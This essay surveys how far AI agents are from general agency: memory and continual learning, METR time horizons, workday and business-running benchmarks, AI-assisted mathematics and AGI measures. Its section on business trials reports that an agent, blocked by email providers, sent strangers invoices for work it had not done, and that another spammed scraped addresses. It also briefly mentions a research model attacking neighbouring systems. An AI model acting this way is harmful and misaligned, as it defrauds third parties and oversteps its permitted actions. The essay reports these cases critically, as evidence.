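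In other experiments, agents improved when the harness extracted lessons from past work. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, with no change to the model, completed more new tasks in a simulated set of apps when it received guidelines drawn from earlier attempts. *Hippo* (2026) describes a memory system that succeeded on 86% of its first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones after learning from 400. Two other memory methods in the same comparison helped at first but later did worse than no memory. Patel's second premise was therefore too strong for whole systems, although the models' weights still don't improve with use.

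### Would a longer context window do?

If an agent could keep six months of work in its context window, it might not need any other kind of memory. Froger and colleagues tested this idea on a smaller scale by enlarging the window for the programming tasks from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that the agent could keep up to 900,000 tokens of its history without summarizing it. Every model had a lower success rate than it had with fresh starts, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek.

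Shrinking the window to 32,000 tokens on the smartphone tasks caused different problems. The models had to summarize so often that their success fell by 2 to 12 points even with fresh starts, and two of them wasted effort recreating information they had discarded. These tests didn't include a searchable log like the one in PRO-LONG, which made small windows much less of a handicap in long games. The tests do show that a bigger window alone is a poor substitute for learning what to keep.

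### Can notes replace practice?

Every student in Patel's saxophone example is a beginner, which weakens the analogy. A language model that reads notes about a company has already learned a lot of accounting. It is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and reads the last player's notes on the set list.

Much of what the accountant learns in six months could also be kept in notes. She could write down that one supplier appears under two names. An agent can also save a whole procedure as a script and rerun it exactly. But the accountant's sense that an invoice looks wrong is harder to put into words. Patel describes a similar problem in programming, where Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because the reason for it was missing from the session summary.

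Even simple facts cause trouble when they change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, then changed which tools worked without telling it. They ran the simulation 50 times. An agent that only ever added notes to its memory did well while those notes were right. After the change, it kept trusting the outdated notes and succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

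Memory does more harm than good if ξ × η is greater than b, where ξ is the probability that an agent sees an outdated note, η is the probability that it follows that note, and b is the benefit of the notes that are still correct. For example, if the agent sees outdated notes 60% of the time and follows half of them, it loses 30 points. If its correct notes gain only 20, it would do better with no notes.

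Zhou and colleagues' solution was to give every note a status. When new results contradict a note about the same subject, the system moves the note to an archive where the agent no longer sees it. The system estimates each note's reliability from its successes, s, and failures, f, as (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2), and retires the note if the estimate falls below 0.3. Under that rule alone, a note that had worked ten times would have to fail 25 times before the system retired it, so a second rule uses only recent results and reacts much faster. With both rules, the success rate after the change was 95%.

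The agent in this experiment was a fixed program that relied on its notes, so the result doesn't show how far language models rely on theirs. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence on that question. Qwen2.5, an older open model, answered all 74 questions correctly when its memory held the current fact and an unrelated one. When an outdated version of the fact replaced the unrelated one, it answered only 33 (45%) correctly, although the current fact was still there and the prompt made clear which was newer. The more recent Qwen3 fell from 100% to 87.8%. Better models may therefore be less easily misled, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

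Correcting a note doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has drawn from it. If a supplier changes its payment terms from 30 days to 60, the agent may update the terms but keep a separate note, based on the old terms, to pay that supplier on the first of each month. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory after the correction and 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

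Letting a model edit its own notes carries the opposite risk, that it will delete notes it should keep. In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), a model decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete related notes each time a new fact arrived. Later searches found no version of 13% of the facts, because the model had deleted notes about people or things that the new fact didn't concern. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the information is lost from the notes rather than the weights.

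An agent also has to use what it remembers. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on the correct, current value in 25 of the 55 cases where their memory system had supplied it, and better retrieval barely changed this.

Researchers have paid more attention to storing notes than to getting rid of them. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with rollback, which means undoing decisions that relied on bad information. None reported how often such recovery worked or what it cost. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on forgetting and rollback, so their search probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

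### What companies have deployed

AI companies now treat outdated notes as a problem for their products. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of "dreaming", a memory system for ChatGPT. A background process reviews past conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT has stored about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which later becomes a note that they went there. Without this update, ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had gone home. OpenAI says it cut the computation needed to serve free users by about a factor of five, which made a wider release practical.

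In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) reports that Anthropic had shipped a similar feature by November. Bronsdon stresses that when ChatGPT "remembers" that somebody is vegetarian, the model itself hasn't learned anything, because the fact is stored only in notes.

Keeping the memory outside the model lets users read and delete notes, which they can't do with weights, and a change to one person's notes doesn't affect anybody else. However, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that, according to OpenAI, the summary users see may not include everything ChatGPT remembers about them.

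### Would retraining do?

Another reply to Patel is that developers could retrain models often. A co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, responding to the essay, described companies adding a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning already resembles the way people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In Greenblatt's view, models are worse at this because they can't judge their own work reliably enough and they learn less from each example. Both are differences of degree that developers can reduce.

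Froger and colleagues also tested one form such training could take. They trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, on 9,600 smartphone tasks. In ordinary training, the model started each task afresh. In their new method, Seq-RL, it took over a session that already contained about 100,000 tokens of history, including many failed tasks, and then did six more tasks in a row. Its reward for each task was 85% its score on that task and 15% its average score on the later ones. A model that completed a task but left behind a faulty script would lose some of its reward if the script lowered its score on the next task.

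They then tested the model on the programming tasks, which were unlike anything in this training.

| Training | Success with fresh starts | Success in one long session |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks, fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% |

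Ordinary training did not improve the model's performance in long sessions, while Seq-RL raised it by more than 16 points. Most of that gain came from practice with a long history, since training on single tasks placed after such a history worked almost as well. Training on six tasks in a row mainly shortened the model's output, by 21% to 41% across the tests. Even with Seq-RL, the model scored six points lower in a long session than when it started each task fresh.

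Seq-RL changes the model's weights only before release, so it is a form of meta-learning, like the coin game described earlier. What the model finds out on the job still goes only into its context and files. Seq-RL also needed many practice tasks. People wrote 27,000 for the project, far more than one company could write to teach an agent the company's habits. That supports Patel's fourth premise for learning one workplace, though it doesn't rule out general training that makes models better learners everywhere.

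Patel later added that AI companies wouldn't spend so much on training models to use particular programs, such as Excel, if those models were about to learn on the job. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces this argument. The argument is weaker than it seems, because training a model on Excel once benefits every copy. That could be worth the money even if each copy could learn Excel on its own.

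### Models that change while they work

Other methods do change the weights during use, but that doesn't by itself make learning last. In test-time training, a model briefly trains on the problem it has been given. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this to Chollet's grid puzzles by fine-tuning a model on variations of each puzzle's worked examples before it answered, which greatly improved its score. But they discarded the changes after each puzzle, so the model didn't carry what it had learned over to the next one.

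Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz proposed a more ambitious design in 2025, called nested learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every token, while others change rarely so that new information doesn't overwrite older knowledge. Their experimental model, Hope, did better than standard designs of similar size at predicting text and at finding facts in long inputs. However, it was small by 2026 standards, and those tests are far less demanding than six months in a job.

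Sutton is more optimistic than most about forgetting, and calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. The main evidence for this algorithm, published by Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues in 2024, mostly concerns a related problem, which is that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Continual backprop prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the units the network uses least. Continual learning requires a network to stay able to learn, but that doesn't guarantee the network will remember what it learned before.

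### How much depends on it

Patel's first premise, that learning on the job is most of what makes workers useful, is the hardest to test. Greenblatt doubted it in 2025 because models were worse than people even at three-hour programming tasks, which leave little time to learn on the job. Hassabis's two gaps also have no obvious connection with memory. A model that makes basic mistakes or can't come up with an original idea might have the same problems after six months at a company.

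Software can also make up for some forgetting by rereading far faster than people can. Suppose a person needs two hours to learn a client's peculiarities and one hour to do each task. They would need 102 hours for 100 tasks if they remembered what they learned, but 300 if they started from nothing each time. A model that can read the client's whole file in a minute loses far less by starting again. But rereading can't recover anything nobody wrote down, such as which approaches failed or which manager says yes when they mean no. Lasting learning therefore matters most in jobs where this unwritten knowledge builds up slowly.

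By that standard, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) may have been harsh in giving GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, since notes can do part of this work. But no system deployed in 2026 comes close to Patel's video editor. Patel predicted roughly this in December 2025, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds of reaching it by the end of 2028. They disagree less about what models lack than about whether AI systems that write most of the code will speed up the research needed to supply it.

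## Pursuing goals over days, and choosing which goals to pursue

An accounts agent that remembers every lesson from its last job still has to get through the next one, and somebody has to decide what the next one is. Suppose a manager gives it one of these instructions:

- "Pay these 40 invoices."
- "Move our accounts to the new software."
- "Find something in our finances that is worth fixing."

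To pay the invoices, the agent only has to carry out a goal. To move the accounts, it also has to split the goal into subgoals, such as exporting the old records and matching supplier names, and complete them in a workable order. For the last instruction, the agent has to come up with a goal itself. These differences are a matter of degree, because nearly every instruction leaves something open, and vaguer instructions leave more of the goal for the agent to supply. Researchers have much better evidence about how agents carry out and split goals than about how they come up with them.

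### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of how long a job an AI system can get through comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the estimate works:

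1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length.
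4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length, which comes to:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. With a β of 0.8, an agent would succeed at 86% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 14% of tasks ten times as long.

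The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Nobody can list the steps of such a task in advance, so a long horizon is evidence that a system can form subgoals as well as follow instructions.

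In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as about a working week, but 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days.

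### How far to trust the figure

METR needed new tasks because its old ones couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Long tasks are also expensive to time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the test, people had done only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% in the new version, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

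The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also be underestimating the horizons, because it averages the times of only the people who finished. A task that most people failed can look as quick as the few successful attempts, and counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

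A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that on METR's older tasks, difficulty for AI systems hardly changes as the time a human needs rises from two minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth looks less impressive as a result, but the rise since March 2025 does not, because it started above 30 minutes.

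### From half the time to nearly always

An employer would rarely accept an accountant who got half of the long jobs wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out how short a task has to be before an agent is reliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive element, halving each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

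success = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at half of 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks. More generally, an agent with horizon H would have success rate s on tasks of length t = H × log₂(1/s).

| Success rate | Longest task, for a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

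Ord suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them ruins the whole task. On this model, an agent can extend its horizon by getting better at repairing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it corrects half of the mistakes that would have ruined the task, its failure rate halves and its horizon doubles, and if it corrects 90%, its horizon is ten times as long.

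METR also publishes 80% horizons, so we can check the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models from that year.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

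Both models were less reliable on short tasks than the formula predicts. If the same proportions held for a 27-hour horizon, the 80% point would be between five and six hours instead of 8.7. The 99% point is much less certain. With the slope implied by GPT-5's figures, METR's curve would put it at about six minutes instead of 23. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

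Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the failure rate probably falls during a task, so agents do worse than his formula predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon and better on longer ones.

Differences between tasks could produce this pattern even if no individual task became safer over time. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and no chance of failing on the rest. In the first hour, 25% of all runs fail. Among the runs still going, the failure rate is about 17% in the second hour and 10% in the third, because the risky tasks drop out first. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent's failures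 are concentrated in this way, a company could find out which kinds of job it does well and keep the others for people.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and can be marked by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is consistent with METR's warning that horizons on all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. The 27-hour figure therefore doesn't describe work in general.

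### A simulated working day

ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, comes closer to an ordinary job because the tasks keep changing. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Over a nine-hour day, the agent has to answer routine requests and keep larger projects moving between departments while new tasks and events arrive. Software checks the result, and the agent passes only if it has met every required responsibility and done nothing the rules prohibit.

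Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 20%. A model could fail a day by forgetting a request, leaving a project unfinished or taking one forbidden action, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

The all-or-nothing rule makes small differences in reliability look large. Suppose a day contained 20 separate responsibilities. An agent that handled each one correctly 98.2% of the time would pass 70% of days, and one that managed 92% would pass only 19%. Most of the tested models may therefore do nearly all of the work correctly. The rule is still reasonable for an unsupervised agent, because a colleague looking for one mistake among 20 pieces of work may have to check them all.

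### Fifteen businesses and no profit

The research company Andon Labs gave its agents far more to decide in a trial that began on 30 November 2026. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) describes the terms in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each model ran five businesses, with $1,000 of capital for each and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting, email and the ability to start other agents to help them. They were not allowed to send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

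All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, which limited both its losses and its chances of finding a customer. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data.

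The conclusion was right as a forecast, because a business that did nothing would have beaten all 15, but it was a poor way to pursue the goal. Suppose an advertisement costs $100 and has a 10% chance of revealing an idea that would earn $5,000 over the next year. The advertisement is worth $400 on average, but after 77 hours it would usually appear only as a $100 loss. The scoring did not count what an agent had learned about its customers. Claude's 11 sales were at least evidence that somebody would pay for what it offered. Two of those sales came from a service called Same Day Funeral Programs, which was also its largest loss, at $503. Few people could make a new business profitable in three days either, so the losses by themselves are weak evidence against the models.

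Earlier trials show more clearly what goes wrong. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, let GPT-5.6 Sol run an existing phone app for 24 hours with the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day searching for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, while the agent's money fell from $350 to $250.50. A failed software test shows the agent what to fix, but when customers don't arrive, the agent has to think of possible reasons and find a way to test them.

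When honest subgoals didn't work, some agents switched to bad ones. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which each model had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Together, the seven models earned nothing. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them unsolicited email. Other agents mostly gave up, and nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial. One, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

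In another Andon Labs experiment, a Gemini model managed a café in Stockholm and made mistakes that seem to have come from forgetting. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged the electricity, the outdoor seating permit and the supplier accounts competently, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought that the earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. Better handling of context would probably prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't help an agent that remembers everything and still can't tell whether to advertise more, change the product or give up.

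### Proving a theorem that somebody else stated

Mathematics seems to be a counterexample, because AI systems have solved problems there that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

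The human partner supplied the goal and some of the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof on this scale depends on many intermediate results, and someone has to think of each one before it can be proved. If Claude was well ahead by the end, it must have been forming many of those subgoals itself. Alpöge's remark doesn't show how much the early guidance mattered. The choice of approach can decide whether years of work lead anywhere, so even a small human contribution at the start might have been essential.

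OpenAI's results from October involved less guidance. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. Nobody steered the model from step to step, so it had to choose the intermediate results itself, although people supplied the list of problems.

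These successes are compatible with a time horizon of 27 hours and with 15 unprofitable businesses, because failed attempts in mathematics do little harm. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of its problems, and its failures on the rest wasted little more than computation. If an agent succeeds half the time and a checker can recognize a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. An accounts agent can't pay a supplier in ten different ways and keep only the correct payment. Mathematics therefore provides excellent evidence that AI systems can pursue a difficult, exact goal through many subgoals of their own, but much less evidence about their reliability where every attempt has consequences.

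None of these systems decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, either. Coming up with such a conjecture, Hassabis's example of originality, is a different achievement. A short program can produce more unproved statements about prime numbers than anybody could read, so the hard part is picking one whose proof would teach mathematicians something.

### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists make smaller choices of this kind every day when they decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models make these choices on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed its own experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, which separates the choice of experiments from the skill needed to carry them out.

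Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing power to make the same progress. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that AI systems can exercise judgement as well as execute plans. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions, and each experiment soon showed whether it had been a good idea.

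METR's update included a task with a less definite aim, which was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the models' designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The two results can be reconciled because the tasks differ. *TasteVal* requires a model to find an efficient route to an answer somebody wants, while designing a useful evaluation requires it to judge what researchers don't yet know and would benefit from knowing. Training may explain part of the difference in performance. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and an automatic check can provide one within minutes for a program or a proof. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile,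 and by then it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the original choice. Models have therefore had far less practice at choosing research directions. But a handful of METR researchers can be wrong about what is useful, and people's proposals for new evaluations are often poor too.

### Could an AI system have discovered general relativity?

Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious test of originality, as The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. If the training data contained nothing written after 1911, the system could not succeed by recalling the answer.

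The choice of cut-off year greatly affects what the test measures. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity, which implies that no influence can travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. He had also argued that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and had used this idea to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only about half the correct amount. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. A system trained on all this would already have the problem and the main clues, though it would still need to make the enormous step of describing gravity as the curvature of space and time. A cut-off of 1904 would be a much better test of whether the system could find the problem itself.

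Researchers could also give too much away in their instructions. Asking the system for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity tells it what to look for. If they ask it only to "advance physics", it might produce a thousand proposals, and somebody would have to recognize the right one. Physicists of the time had rival theories, such as Gunnar Nordström's, published soon after 1911, which was also consistent with special relativity but gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. If modern physicists picked Einstein's equations out of the thousand, they would be supplying the judgement that the test was supposed to measure. To pass convincingly, the system would have to pick out the right theory without their help and say which observation would confirm it.

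Even with good instructions, the test has practical problems. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models train on, so a system might fail to discover general relativity only because it had too little training text. A system that missed general relativity might also have made another discovery that nobody was looking for.

### What would count as finding a problem?

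The ARC Prize Foundation intends its next test, ARC-AGI-4, to probe an "invention gap", the difference between working out what somebody else has designed, as in the foundation's current games, and coming up with something new. A test of invention can't rely on a list of expected answers, because an idea the designers had already written down wouldn't be new. It could instead measure how well a solution works, for example by counting the steps in a new method of multiplying matrices, which would allow it to score ideas the designers hadn't expected. The designers would still have decided what counted as better, so such a test could detect new ideas without showing whether a system can find new goals.

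A system that finds its own problem should not have taken it from its instructions or from something it had read, such as the open questions at the end of a research paper. It should also have chosen the problem because solving it would achieve something. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which checks whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions would have different effects, could be adapted to check this. Researchers could tell the system that somebody solved the problem last week, or that the answer would make no difference to anything else, and see whether it dropped the problem. A system that carried on regardless would be producing research questions out of habit.

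Other people have to judge whether the problem was worth finding, and that may take years. A fair trial would ask experts to rate a mix of proposals from AI systems and human researchers without knowing which were which. It would then fund work on the best proposals from each group and compare the results a year or two later. The second stage matters because experts sometimes reject good ideas, and because a fluent proposal can sound better than it is.

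Few people would pass such a test often. Doctoral students commonly get their topics from supervisors, and Alpöge chose a problem that had been famous for more than a century. Finding important new problems is therefore too high a standard for general agency, which doesn't require a system to have purposes of its own. But an agent does need a modest version of this ability in situations nobody prepared it for. If the accounts agent finds one supplier under two names while moving the records, it should recognize that the company may have been paying some invoices twice, and that this is worth looking into even though nobody asked.

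It should then tell the manager before acting on it. Nobody had asked for Qwen's invoices either, or for the attack by Anthropic's research model on neighbouring systems after its assigned target had shut down. In both cases the agent filled a gap in its instructions with a goal that served the task but harmed other people. The more freedom an agent has to choose goals, the more important it is that it can tell which ones the people it works for would accept.

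## Measuring the gap as a whole

Each component of general agency has its own tests, but employers, governments and AI companies also want to know how big the gap is overall. Some researchers have tried to measure it by testing a system on a list of human mental abilities, while others give the system real jobs and count how many it does properly. The two methods can give very different results. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on the best-known list of abilities but completed 1.7% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard.

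### Profiles of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten counts for 10% of the total score.

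| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

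The tests of memory storage are ordinary requests, such as recalling a shopping list from earlier or applying a new balance sheet format the user explained that week. Neither model scored any points on them. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the table. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, takes its AI ability scores from it.

The total is a poor measure of general agency because of how the points are divided. Planning and working out an unstated rule from feedback are worth one point each out of 100, while the quality of the system's speaking voice is worth three. A system with no planning, no adaptation of this kind and no lasting memory could still score 88%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition leaves out autonomous action, and that covering many subjects isn't the same as coping with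 new conditions. But it says the list is hard to manipulate, because psychologists drew it up beforehand and a developer can't pass by picking the abilities its model already has.

Ryan Burnell, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that earlier efforts didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people carefully enough. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

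Evaluators would test a system on private tasks that an independent party had checked. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed. But the profiles DeepMind has published are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google launched a public competition to fill those gaps when it announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

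One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties, a standard most people would not meet. Only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and one in 11 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5.

### Real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests finished work, so it doesn't require a theory of which abilities matter. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the project counts as automated if the agent's version is at least as good.

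| Date | System | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable 5's results were missing some projects, but The Decoder reports that the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all of them.

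Better models don't account for all of the rise between October and July. The agents tested in July also had stronger harnesses, access to more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

In the first round, about 46% of the failed projects were below professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. By July, some failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional up close. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured.

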